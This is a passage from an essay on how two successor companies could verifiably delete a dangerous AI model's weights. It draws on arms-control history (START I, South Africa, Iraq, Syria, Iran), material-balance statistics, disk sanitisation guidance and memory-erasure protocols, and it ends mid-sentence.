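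**Release from liability.** A company that lists every copy of a dangerous model, and explains why it is dangerous, gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. Each successor will want the other to give up its claims. This promise is easy to secure, because both can sign releases in advance and leave them with a lawyer, who hands them over when an inspector confirms the deletion. The releases should lapse if a copy surfaces. They should also bind whoever later owns or manages either company, so that nobody can claim, as Russia did about Ukraine, that a change of leadership cancelled the promise. The releases cannot stop a regulator or an injured customer from suing. Only a legislature, a court or the claimants themselves could remove that risk.

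**Protection of staff.** Engineers need to know that they can tell an inspector about a forgotten copy of a model's weights without losing their jobs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the American nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt the development of AI much smarter than people. Article X of the draft would ban retaliation against people who report violations, cancel any non-disclosure agreement that would silence them, and offer them asylum.

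A and B could waive their own non-disclosure agreements on the day they sign, so no one would have to trust them to do it later. They could also pay severance into a fund that neither controls. On jobs, Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which was set up in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. Quiet blacklisting by a future employer would be much harder to prevent, because an engineer might never learn why the job offers stopped.

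**Access to a safer model.** A successor that deletes its best product will want a replacement to sell, perhaps from the other successor or from a competitor that wants the dangerous model gone. If the supplier hands over the weights of a safer model at the moment of deletion, neither side has to wait for the other. If it offers only a service, it could cut off access later. A deposit from the supplier works well against this because the customer would notice an outage immediately. With the chance of discovery close to one, the deposit needs to be little more than the access is worth.

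Computing equipment could also serve as collateral. In their notes on states that leave the treaty, Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install killswitches that let each permanently shut down the other's large groups of AI chips. Alternatively, chips could need regular approval from several parties to keep working, or the parties could put important equipment in a third country, which could confiscate it. A and B could adopt a smaller version and lose their data centres if a hidden copy were found. An arbitrator should hold the switches, though, because a company that could shut down its competitor might invent a reason to do so.

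### Leaving the agreement

Arms control treaties usually let a state leave if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences. In 1993 North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT, but it changed its mind before the notice ran out. It announced its withdrawal again in 2003, and many governments still do not accept that it left. The Budapest Memorandum has no exit clause, and Russia never claimed to be using one.

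Article XV of the MIRI draft would require a state to give 12 months' notice before leaving. During that year, the state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must also place its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment under approved control, or make them permanently inoperable. Article XII still applies after the state leaves. It allows sanctions first and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes against any state, member or not, that tries to build superintelligent AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the certification and disarmament duties go beyond what they found in earlier treaties, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea.

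The clause probably works better as a warning than as a procedure. A state that wants to leave to build superintelligence is unlikely to spend a year handing over the chips it needs. It would more likely stop cooperating, and the other members would then have to decide whether to use force.

Another gap in the draft is that a state could surrender all its large clusters and still run a hidden copy of a saved model on its remaining chips, though only for a small number of users. The draft treats a group of chips as large if it has more computing capacity than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them have 1,280 gigabytes, enough to load the 1-terabyte model in the invented example.

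Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes a much easier exit. His agreement would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for loosening the limits. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could leave earlier, with four months' notice, because of extraordinary events.

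He bases the four months on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a country outside the agreement suddenly started to catch up, members would need to be able to respond in about that time. He assumes that members cannot shut down each other's chips, so their reputations are the main thing keeping them in, and he worries that a state with no acceptable way out would cheat. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

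The two proposals differ largely because they make different assumptions about enforcement. Companies A and B would be closer to Finke's case, since neither can bomb the other's data centre. But he is writing about limits that members can loosen later, and a deletion can't be loosened. If B left the agreement a month after both companies had wiped their copies, A could not get its model back. Ukraine has the same problem with the NPT, since it could legally leave the treaty but would not get its warheads back.

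The companies' right to leave should therefore end when the deletion begins. Before that, either could withdraw after, say, a month's notice, with every declared copy sealed in the meantime. Once deletion begins, the promise not to keep a copy should be permanent. A promise not to build an equivalent model needs an end date, because other companies will probably be able to train one cheaply within a few years, and A and B would then be the only ones still forbidden to.

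## How inspectors confirm destruction of material assets

Russia and Ukraine could trade warheads for fuel month by month because each could count what the other sent. Confirming that a dangerous asset no longer exists takes more than counting. Inspectors have good methods for testing whether a declaration is correct, at least for large metal objects. Testing whether it is complete depends on old production records, arithmetic and the inspected government's willingness to let inspectors look around. These rarely remove all doubt.

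### Cutting up missiles under START I

START I, which came into force in December 1994, included a protocol that specified how to destroy each kind of equipment, so the parties could not decide for themselves what "eliminate" meant. The negotiators chose kinds of damage that are easy to see and expensive to repair.

| Item | What the crew had to do | How the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
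| Missile silo | Destroy the door, then dig the silo out to at least 8 metres or blow it up to at least 6 | Satellites, for 90 days before the crew filled the hole |
| Heavy bomber | Cut off the tail and wings and cut the fuselage in two | Inspectors and satellites |
| Missile for a mobile launcher | Cut up or crush the motor casings and nozzles | Inspectors on the spot |

Crews had to cut a bomber's tail and fuselage at places that were obviously not factory joints, because a bomber separated at its joints can be put back together. Inspectors confirmed the type and number of mobile missiles before the cutting began, so that nobody could substitute something less valuable.

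Completeness was manageable too, because silos and bomber bases are hard to hide from satellites. Treaties call satellites and other remote sensors that a state operates for itself "national technical means", and the parties to START I agreed not to interfere with them. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari), which draws on a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties, reports ten such promises, all from treaties between two parties.

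Ukraine destroyed its last SS-24 silo in October 2001. But START I covered missiles, launchers and bombers, and did not require anyone to destroy warheads. Once a warhead was off its missile, the treaty's inspectors had no right to follow it.

### Ukrainian monitors in Russia

In March 1992 Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, stopped shipments of tactical nuclear weapons to Russia, complaining that he had no assurance Russia was destroying them. Shipments resumed after the two governments agreed in April that Ukrainian observers could monitor the destruction. The annex to the Trilateral Statement gave Ukraine a similar right for the first 200 strategic warheads.

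Ukraine could send monitors to watch the dismantling, but the annex has only one sentence about them. It does not name a plant or mention instruments, records or access to the rooms where technicians took the warheads apart. How much the monitors saw in practice is unclear.

Ukrainian officers had one advantage over most inspectors, since their own country had held the warheads. They could record the serial numbers before a train left and compare them with the numbers on the warheads that reached the plant, which would be a simple chain of custody. The chain is weakest when a technician opens the casing, because the number identifies only the casing, and the uranium or plutonium goes into a container that looks like any other. A monitor in the corridor could count warheads going in and containers coming out, but could not tell what the containers held without an instrument. Ukraine also had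 no promise that Russia would never build the cores into new weapons.

Under the contract to buy 500 tons of Russian highly enriched uranium, American monitors observed a later stage, visiting the plants that diluted the uranium and measuring its enrichment. They could confirm that bomb-grade uranium went into the pipes and reactor-grade uranium came out, but they could not tell which warheads it had come from.

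### Identifying a warhead without seeing its design

A chain of custody also has to start with a real warhead. A dishonest holder could deliver a steel casing with some scrap uranium inside and keep the weapon.

Inspectors needn't open every container to deter a state from delivering fakes. Suppose a state delivers 200 containers and 10 are fakes. An inspector who picks 50 at random has about a 95% chance of including at least one fake. If only one container is a fake, the chance falls to 25%. Random checks are therefore much more likely to catch large frauds than small ones.

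Checking the container the inspector has picked is harder, because a warhead's radiation reveals a lot about its design, which the owner wants to keep secret. The NPT also forbids nuclear states from helping others acquire a bomb. Engineers have therefore developed information barriers, instruments that take a detailed measurement inside a sealed box and show the inspector only a green or red light.

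Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a device that would check a few agreed attributes. It would test whether plutonium was present, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was low enough for weapons material, and whether the mass exceeded an agreed minimum. Uranium is harder to check because its radiation is weaker and easier to shield.

The host worries that the inspection device will leak secrets, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to give a passing result. A common solution is for the two sides to build several identical devices together and let the inspector choose at random which one to use and which one to take apart afterwards.

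A lump of plutonium could still pass an attribute test without being a warhead. Inspectors can instead compare each item with one everybody accepts as genuine, such as a warhead the inspector picks at random from deployed missiles. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak published a way to make that comparison without recording any secrets.

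1. Neutrons pass through an item and strike an array of detectors. For the genuine warhead, detector *i* would count Tᵢ neutrons. The full set of counts amounts to a picture of the design, so nobody may see it.
2. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count of N − Tᵢ, where N is a fixed number larger than any of the Tᵢ.
3. The inspector places the item in the beam. If detector *i* counts Mᵢ more neutrons, it ends at N − Tᵢ + Mᵢ.
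4. If the item matches the genuine warhead, Mᵢ equals Tᵢ and every detector ends at about N. The inspector sees a blank picture, whatever the design.

A host could try to cheat by choosing starting counts that make a fake look blank. To prevent this, the host prepares several sets of detectors and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on each item, including the genuine warhead. Starting counts that hide a fake could then produce a visible pattern on the genuine warhead. The host also has to add the right amount of random noise to the starting counts, because the noise could otherwise reveal part of the picture.

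No arms control treaty has used either kind of device to confirm warheads. If one did, inspectors could be confident that each item presented to them was real, but they would not know whether the owner had left other warheads in storage.

### The material balance

For completeness, uranium inspectors start with bookkeeping. Over a given period, the amount missing is

missing = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

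If a plant starts the year with 400 kilograms of U-235, receives 300, ships 280 and ends with 395, then 25 kilograms are unaccounted for (400 + 300 − 280 − 395 = 25). That is the IAEA's significant quantity for HEU.

The 25-kilogram shortfall may be only measurement error. Let σ be the standard deviation of the combined errors in the material balance. If no material is missing, results will scatter around zero, so inspectors have to set an alarm level that such results seldom reach. If they accept false alarms 5% of the time and the errors are normally distributed, that level is 1.645σ.

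A plant that has lost 25 kilograms will get results that scatter around 25. To catch it 95% of the time, the alarm level has to be at least 1.645σ below 25. Both conditions can hold only if

25 ≥ 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

so σ can be at most about 7.6 kilograms, with the alarm at 12.5. The chance of noticing the loss falls quickly when the measurements are worse.

| Measurement error (σ) | Alarm level at 5% false alarms | Chance of detecting a 25 kg loss |
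|---|---|---|
| 5 kg | 8.2 kg | Over 99% |
| 7.6 kg | 12.5 kg | 95% |
| 15 kg | 24.7 kg | 51% |
| 25 kg | 41.1 kg | 26% |
| 50 kg | 82.2 kg | 13% |

Large plants are harder to check because the error grows with the amount measured. If σ is half a percent of the material that passes through, the limit of 7.6 kilograms allows a plant to handle about 1,500 kilograms between balances. A plant that handles ten times as much would have to calculate its balance more often or measure more precisely. But frequent balances bring more false alarms. With a 5% chance each month, and independent errors, a plant with no missing material has a 46% chance of at least one alarm in a year. Inspectors therefore measure again after an alarm before they accuse anyone.

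A more basic weakness of the method is that it takes the opening stock as given. If a government hid 100 kilograms before the first inspection and left them out of the books, every later balance would still add up. After a break-up, the successor may inherit the false books and believe them. Inspectors then have to work out how much the holder could have produced before inspections began. They can't do this for files, because anyone who has a file can make unlimited copies.

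### South Africa: checking the records

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and had begun a seventh. F. W. de Klerk ended the programme after he became president in 1989. Technicians took the weapons apart, melted down the uranium and destroyed most of the design documents. The country joined the NPT in July 1991, but de Klerk did not reveal until March 1993 that the bombs had existed, so inspectors could not watch them being dismantled.

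The inspectors in South Africa had access to the uranium itself, the daily operating records of the enrichment plant that had made it, some records of the dismantling, and staff who were willing to talk. They could also go where they liked. They used the records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced, and compared that with the amount in storage. The U-235 accounts at first appeared to have a gap, but after working through the records, the inspectors judged that the declared amounts were consistent with the plant's history. They also had the shafts that South Africa had dug for a nuclear test put out of use.

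The IAEA reported in 1993 that it had found nothing to contradict South Africa's account. It could not be certain, because a few missing kilograms would fall within the measurement error for a decade's production. The inspectors' work was easier because one plant had made all the highly enriched uranium, so they had one set of production records to check, and because the government badly wanted them to believe its account.

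### Iraq: destruction without witnesses

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles under international supervision. Iraq declared some of them and, that summer, secretly destroyed much of the rest, along with many of the records. The following March it admitted destroying missiles, but it did not admit having made biological weapons until 1995.

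UN inspectors then had to confirm destruction that had already happened. They accounted for all but two of the 819 Scud missiles that the Soviet Union had sold Iraq. They knew the starting number from Soviet sales figures, and they accounted for the missiles by checking records of use and digging up the remains of destroyed ones, such as engines.

Iraq said it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and poured away whatever was left in 1991. No independent source confirmed either claim. Inspectors calculated from Iraq's imports of growth medium that it could have made considerably more. They could test the soil where Iraq said it had dumped the anthrax, but they could not tell from traces how many litres had been poured there.

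The American and British governments cited the missing anthrax among their reasons for invading Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched afterwards, found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq's late account was true on the main point, but Iraq had destroyed the evidence needed to prove it. A company that wiped its disks before the inspector arrived would have the same difficulty proving its account, even if it had acted honestly.

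### Syria: a cooperative successor

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships had carried the last of them abroad by June 2014, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's inspectorate, confirmed that the declared stock had been destroyed. For the declared chemicals, this was a model operation, even though it took place during a civil war.

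Syria's list of its chemical weapons was false. OPCW staff found traces of undeclared nerve agents and inconsistent records, and Syria repeatedly amended its declaration. In April 2017 its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun. When rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, 19 of the 26 discrepancies that inspectors had raised were still unresolved.

The new Syrian government wanted to help the inspectors. The OPCW's director-general visited Damascus in February 2025, and a team went back to work in Syria the next month. The organisation now suspected more than 100 places of being connected to the programme, in addition to the 26 that Assad's government had declared. Looters had been through some of them. Israel said it had bombed suspected chemical weapons sites within days of Assad's fall, to keep the weapons away from extremists, and the OPCW worried that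 the strikes would destroy evidence.

This case is the most like a company's break-up. The old holder knew where everything was and lied about it. The new government was willing to tell the truth but didn't have that knowledge, so it could offer only access, surviving papers and help finding people who had worked in the programme. An inspector dealing with companies A and B should expect the same and look for the former engineers early.

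### Iran: the missing stockpile

Iran has not broken up, but it is the best current example of how quickly a good account of nuclear material can lose its value. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60% when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, and the agency estimated the rest from Iran's reports and the plants' operating records. At 60%, the whole amount contains about 265 kilograms of U-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The unverified 8 kilograms contain less than 5 kilograms of U-235, and inspectors seldom have a more complete account than this.

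The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June, after the United States had joined the attack, and Iran suspended cooperation. That broke what the agency calls continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of seals, cameras and visits that lets inspectors rely on earlier measurements. Iran's safeguards agreement requires it to send a special report on its nuclear material after an event like this (Liechtenstein, 2025, *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*), but it has not done so. A deal made in Cairo that September got inspectors into some undamaged sites, but Iran cancelled it on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution critical of Iran. In February 2026 the agency saw in satellite images that vehicles were regularly using the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. Iran refused the agency's request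 to go in. Three weeks later the United States and Israel attacked again.

In June 2026 the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum to end the war. The United States had wanted Iran's enriched uranium out of the country, but the compromise set "down-blending on site" under IAEA supervision as the minimum method (DeCamp, *MoU Released by the US Says Enriched Uranium Will Be Downblended*, 2026). The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, insisted that this meant inspections, and told reporters that the first task would be to check whether the agency's seals were intact and whether anything was missing (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). Iranian officials answered that the bombed sites would stay closed until there was a final deal.

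There was no final deal. Iran's foreign minister complained that fighting had resumed 15 days after the agreement, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. The memorandum ended on 17 August, and The Indian Express' *The Iran-US MoU ends today* (2026) lists several violations. In mid-November Grossi reported that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted material. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) adds that inspectors had also lost track of 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. In the previous quarter they had visited only the Bushehr power plant, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

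By late November Iran was willing to negotiate about the stock but not to send it abroad. Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that on 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand access to the bombed sites unless it condemned the attacks. No one outside Iran had confirmed any down-blending.

If Iran ever agrees to dilute its highly enriched uranium, confirming the dilution will be fairly easy. Blending 440.9 kilograms with natural uranium down to 4.4% would produce about 7 tons of reactor-grade material, which inspectors can weigh and sample. Accounting for the full stockpile would be harder if Iran presented only 399 kilograms. The missing 42 kilograms would contain 25 kilograms of U-235, one significant quantity, and Iran could say that the bombing had scattered or buried the material. Inspectors could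 have dismissed that claim before the strikes, but now they would have to dig through rubble to check it, much as their predecessors did in Iraq.

Iran may also have sites that the IAEA has never seen. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025, and inspectors had still not been inside when the agency said it was "increasingly concerned", according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In June the agency had admitted that it did not know exactly where the plant was.

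The ordinary safeguards agreement under the NPT centres on nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, so it gives inspectors little help in confirming that other equipment has been destroyed. The Arms Control Association's *The Trump Administration Must Prioritize Verification in Iran Talks* points out that the agreement does not let them account for centrifuges that Iran has built but not installed. A state that hid both centrifuges and some 60% uranium could finish the enrichment in secret. The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA introduced in 1997 after Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme from its inspectors, gives them access to centrifuge workshops and other supporting sites. Iran stopped applying it in February 2021. The association suggests that if some of the uranium can't be found, inspectors should be allowed to monitor the remaining centrifuges more closely in return.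 This seems sensible, since a hidden stock of 60% uranium is much less dangerous without machines to enrich it further.

### Who does the inspecting

Governments have inspected each other, created a new organisation for the purpose, or borrowed inspectors from an existing one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that the parties inspect each other in 95% of the mechanisms in two-party treaties, while 47.4% of the mechanisms in treaties with many members use inspectors from an institution.

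The most thorough mutual inspections took place under the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union that banned their intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived next to a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and watched every truck that left. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Both sides knew what to look for and had a strong motive to look carefully.

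International inspectors have less of a stake in the result than national teams do, so their findings are harder to dismiss as propaganda. Using a single body also saves dozens of members from inspecting one another. International inspectors use cameras, seals and other remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as national teams, by the same count. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, which it could hardly do if people had to monitor every site in person.

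In 2026 the Arms Control Association warned Washington against separate American inspections in Iran. It argued that a bilateral scheme could interfere with the IAEA's work and encourage other states to ask for special terms. It thought American monitors could still watch the down-blending if their checks were secondary to the IAEA's.

Still, an international body's neutrality depends on its members. Iran complains that the United States and Israel have used the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, and attacks have twice followed IAEA findings. In November 2026 the US State Department offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran objected that the money could tempt inspectors to spy for Washington, and Grossi had to write to Tehran about protecting confidential information, according to The Business Times. Iraq had made similar complaints, and in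 January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspection effort to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services. Anyone who offers a reward to informants should publicly declare inspectors ineligible.

Having companies A and B inspect each other, following the historical pattern for two parties, would be a mistake if they compete, because A's engineers could learn B's trade secrets while searching for copies. An independent examiner, with one observer from each company, would reduce this problem but would be expensive. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to an estimate by Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

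### How much doubt to accept

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban needed visits to suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven. Each number was a government's judgement about how much uncertainty it could accept. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that no seismologist had calculated either one. The talks on a full ban failed, and the treaty signed that summer did not ban underground tests.

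The material balance involves the same kind of judgement, because statistics can't determine whether a missed theft or a false alarm is worse. Physics doesn't require a 95% chance of detection or a 5% rate of false alarms either. A government that feared false accusations might insist on a 1% rate. With the same measurement error of 7.6 kilograms, the alarm level would rise from 12.5 to 17.7 kilograms, and the chance of catching a 25-kilogram theft would drop to 83%. A government that feared a secret bomb would want a lower alarm level, even though it would cause more false alarms.

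Politicians can also use doubt about verification to get the result they already wanted. During the test-ban debates, opponents correctly pointed out that a cheater could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. They assumed that such a cavity would be easy to dig unnoticed, while the ban's supporters assumed it would be hard, and the measurements alone supported neither assumption. Daley takes this history from the political scientist Nancy Gallagher and expects the same contest over any limits on AI.

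In the four cases here, the response depended at least as much on politics as on the size of the gap.

| Case | What inspectors could not settle | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1993 | Whether the production records were exact | Accepted the declaration |
| Iraq, 2003 | How much anthrax and nerve agent it had destroyed | The United States and its allies invaded, while France, Germany and Russia wanted more inspections |
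| Syria, 2014–24 | Nineteen discrepancies in its declaration | Kept asking, and suspended its voting rights in the OPCW in 2021 |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Where its entire stock of HEU was | The United States and Israel bombed it again, while the IAEA's board put off reporting it to the Security Council |

The board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, over uranium traces at undeclared sites. Such a finding normally leads to a report to the Security Council, but the board deliberately held back to give Iran more time, on occasions listed by the UK government (2026). It voted to report Iran in September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against (Al-Monitor, 2026), although all the members had the same evidence.

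More access does not always reduce doubt to a level both sides accept. Inspectors who see more of a site also learn more of its secrets, so the inspected party resists, and critics cite the resulting gaps to demand still more access. Daley thinks this cycle will be worse for AI, because the software that helps inspectors detect cheating will also help them infer secrets from harmless data. He suggests that the parties test their methods together beforehand on agreed cheating scenarios and publish the range of uncertainty. An international group of seismologists did this for test-ban monitoring, though it took two decades.

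A and B could run a much smaller test before they sign. Each could hide a few harmless marked files on its own machines and see how many the examiner finds. The share found would be a rough estimate of the chance of discovery, on which the size of the deposit depends. They could then agree on the failure rate they will tolerate before any accusation is made.

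## Proving that a machine has been erased

Suppose company A declares a server in its data centre with 2 terabytes of working memory and 100 terabytes of storage. A admits that the server held the 1-terabyte model but says it has wiped everything, and B wants proof. Leaving aside copies on other machines, this is the part of the digital problem engineers have come closest to solving.

Most guidance on wiping disks is for honest owners who worry that a stranger will find their old data. A smaller academic field develops proofs of secure erasure for machines that may give false answers. A and B need this second kind of evidence, but the drives in A's server limit what either kind can show.

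### Wiping storage to the American standard

The current American guidance is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), also called SP 800-88 revision 2, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in September 2025 to replace a 2014 version. In the July 2025 draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard define sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". They describe three methods. "Clearing" a disk overwrites every location that a user can reach, which stops somebody who simply plugs the disk in and looks. "Purging" it prevents even a state-of-the-art laboratory from recovering the data, while leaving the device potentially usable. "Destroying" it gives the same protection and also makes the device useless for storage.

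Careful owners used to overwrite a hard drive many times, sometimes as many as 39. The draft advises against this because the extra passes add very little protection. Where the new data goes matters more. Flash memory, which most fast drives use, can't normally overwrite old data in place. The drive's controller, a small computer inside it, writes the new version to a fresh block and marks the old block as invalid. Drives also have spare capacity to spread the wear. In the draft's example, a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage makes 900 available to the user, so overwriting all 900 could leave old data in the other 124.

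Ahn and Lee (2022), in *Security of IoT Device*, explain why old data can stay in a drive's invalid blocks for a long time. Erasing a block wears it down, so a manufacturer that guarantees only 1,000 erasures per block has a reason to make the drive erase rarely. The user can't see the invalid blocks, but somebody who takes over the drive's controller can read them.

Many drives have a built-in sanitise command that also reaches the spare blocks, but the owner has to trust that the manufacturer implemented it properly. According to NIST's announcement, the final version of its *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* discusses how to establish that trust and refers readers to an engineering standard, IEEE 2883, for most of the technical details.

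Physical destruction is the easiest method for B's observer to understand, but shooting a hole through a drive or bending it may leave parts that a laboratory can read. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend against shredding and pulverising for all but the least sensitive data, because modern drives store data so densely and use such hard materials. Magnets reliably erase magnetic disks only if their strength suits the disk, and they are unreliable for flash. Melting and burning avoid these problems.

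| Method | What B still has to trust |
|---|---|
| Overwriting | That no old data remains in the spare blocks |
| Built-in sanitise command | That the manufacturer implemented it properly and A really ran it |
| Cryptographic erasure | That A encrypted the data from the start and kept no copy of the key |
| Melting or burning | That A handed over every drive |

After a wipe, the owner's staff check whether the tool reported success and fill in a certificate. The guidance assumes that the owner knows where its sensitive data is and wants it gone, which is reasonable for a hospital selling old computers. But in A's case, the certificate would be about as good as evidence as the sworn statements the FTC accepts.

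### Erasing only the key

Cryptographic erasure destroys the key to encrypted data but leaves the data in place. Some drives encrypt everything they store, and the user cannot turn this off. Erasing the key on such a drive usually takes a fraction of a second, whatever its size.

Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against cryptographic erasure if the owner turned encryption on after storing sensitive data, or does not know whether that happened. They also warn that a key kept in a backup or by an escrow agent could unlock the data later. In cloud storage, the method may be the only option, because the customer has no access to the physical disks. A host that encrypts each customer's data with a different key can also erase one customer's data and keep everyone else's, which would help if its disks hold the dangerous model alongside other companies' files.

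The encrypted data survives, so someone could read it if the encryption proved weak. This risk seems tolerable for model weights, because they lose most of their value within a few years.

The key is a bigger problem because it is easy to copy. If A shows B a drive full of unreadable data, B cannot tell whether an engineer has the key written on a card at home. Cryptographic erasure therefore protects A well against a stranger who finds the drive, but it does not protect B against A unless they split the key between them beforehand.

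### Filling the machine with random data

In 2010 Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a different approach for cheap devices such as sensors, which are easy to infect with malware. An infected device can misreport its contents, so their method makes it store so much new data that nothing else fits. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) describes the procedure, which for A's server would go as follows.

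1. B's examiner connects a checking computer, which sends the server random data exactly as large as the server's whole memory.
2. The server stores the data, overwriting whatever was there.
3. The server uses the last few bytes it received as a key and computes a keyed digest, a short number that depends on the key and on every bit of the data.
4. The server returns the digest. The examiner accepts it only if it is correct and arrives before a deadline.

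Random data cannot be compressed. To keep 100 bits of its old contents, the server would have to drop 100 bits of the random data and guess them later, with a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of success, or about 1 in 10³⁰. Keeping a whole model would mean guessing trillions of bits.

The key has to arrive after all the data, because a server that had it from the start could compute the digest as the data arrived and throw each piece away. The checking computer generates the key in advance, so it can compute the digest this way and doesn't need a 100-terabyte disk of its own.

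The server sends back only a number of about 32 bytes, so the examiner learns nothing about its old contents. A could therefore let B's examiner test a machine that had held trade secrets, which a search of the disks would reveal.

Gil-Pons and colleagues note that Perito and Tsudik argued only informally that the method is secure and did not specify what properties the digest needs. The guarantee is also narrower than "erasure" suggests. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (Trujillo-Rasua, 2019) defines success as a moment in the exchange when the checker and the device hold identical data as large as the device's writable memory. The device then has no room for a working copy of the old contents, but a laboratory might still be able to recover faint traces of them.

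### How long a server would take

A 100-gigabit-per-second link carries 12.5 gigabytes per second. Filling the 2 terabytes of working memory takes 160 seconds, and filling the 100 terabytes of storage takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The checker has to fill both in one session. If it tested them separately, A could move the weights to the disks during the memory test and back during the disk test.

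The server then has to read all 102 terabytes again to compute the digest. An ordinary digest function processes the data in order and would take about 14 hours at 2 gigabytes per second. A function that can use many processors at once might finish in another 2.3 hours, if the drives kept up.

An honest server might also fail the test. Manufacturers of good hard disks commonly allow for one unreadable bit in every 10¹⁵ read. At that rate, reading 100 terabytes (8 × 10¹⁴ bits) from hard disks would carry about a 55% chance of at least one error, and a single wrong bit changes the entire digest. A separate digest for each section of storage would confine the effect of an error to one section, which the examiner could test again.

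### Help from another machine

The 2010 method assumes that the checker knows how much memory the machine has and that no other machine helps it. If another machine could help, A could easily cheat by forwarding the random data to a neighbouring server, which would store it and compute the digest while the model stayed on A's server.

Researchers working on wireless devices have proposed preventing outside help by jamming nearby radio signals or putting the device in a metal cage that blocks them. Trujillo-Rasua objected that attackers can get around jamming, and that it may be illegal on some radio bands. He instead suggested limiting where a helper could be. He proved that, under standard assumptions, no protocol can work if a helper may be arbitrarily close to the checker. A protocol can work if every helper is at least some minimum distance away.

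*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents three protocols based on this idea, with proofs of how often a cheater would succeed. In all three, after the device has filled its memory, the checker repeatedly requests a randomly chosen block and times the reply. Between requests, a distant helper with unlimited memory and computing power may send the device any information. But the helper cannot receive a request and send back an answer before the time runs out, so the device has to answer from its own memory.

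If the device has used a share c of its memory for something else, it can answer about 1 − c of the questions. Its chance of passing r rounds is therefore roughly

(1 − c)^r

In an example by Bursuc and colleagues, a device with 100 kilobytes of memory contains 6 kilobytes of malware. After 112 rounds, the chance that the device passes without erasing the malware is below one in a thousand. The table applies the same formula to A's server, for both the 1-terabyte model and the compressed 250-gigabyte version.

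| Memory tested | Hidden copy | Rounds for a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TB of working memory | 1 TB | 10 |
| 2 TB of working memory | 250 GB | 52 |
| All 102 TB | 1 TB | 702 |
| All 102 TB | 250 GB | 2,815 |

A server would need only seconds or minutes to answer a few thousand short questions, so the number of rounds is not an obstacle. The exact bounds are slightly weaker than this formula gives, particularly when the blocks are small.

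The simplest of the three protocols sends random data for the whole memory, as Perito and Tsudik's does. The other two send only a short seed, from which the device computes data to fill its memory. An ordinary random number generator would not be safe here, because a cheater could keep the seed, discard the data and recompute any block on demand. Bursuc and colleagues therefore arrange the blocks in a network, or graph, in which each block depends on earlier ones:

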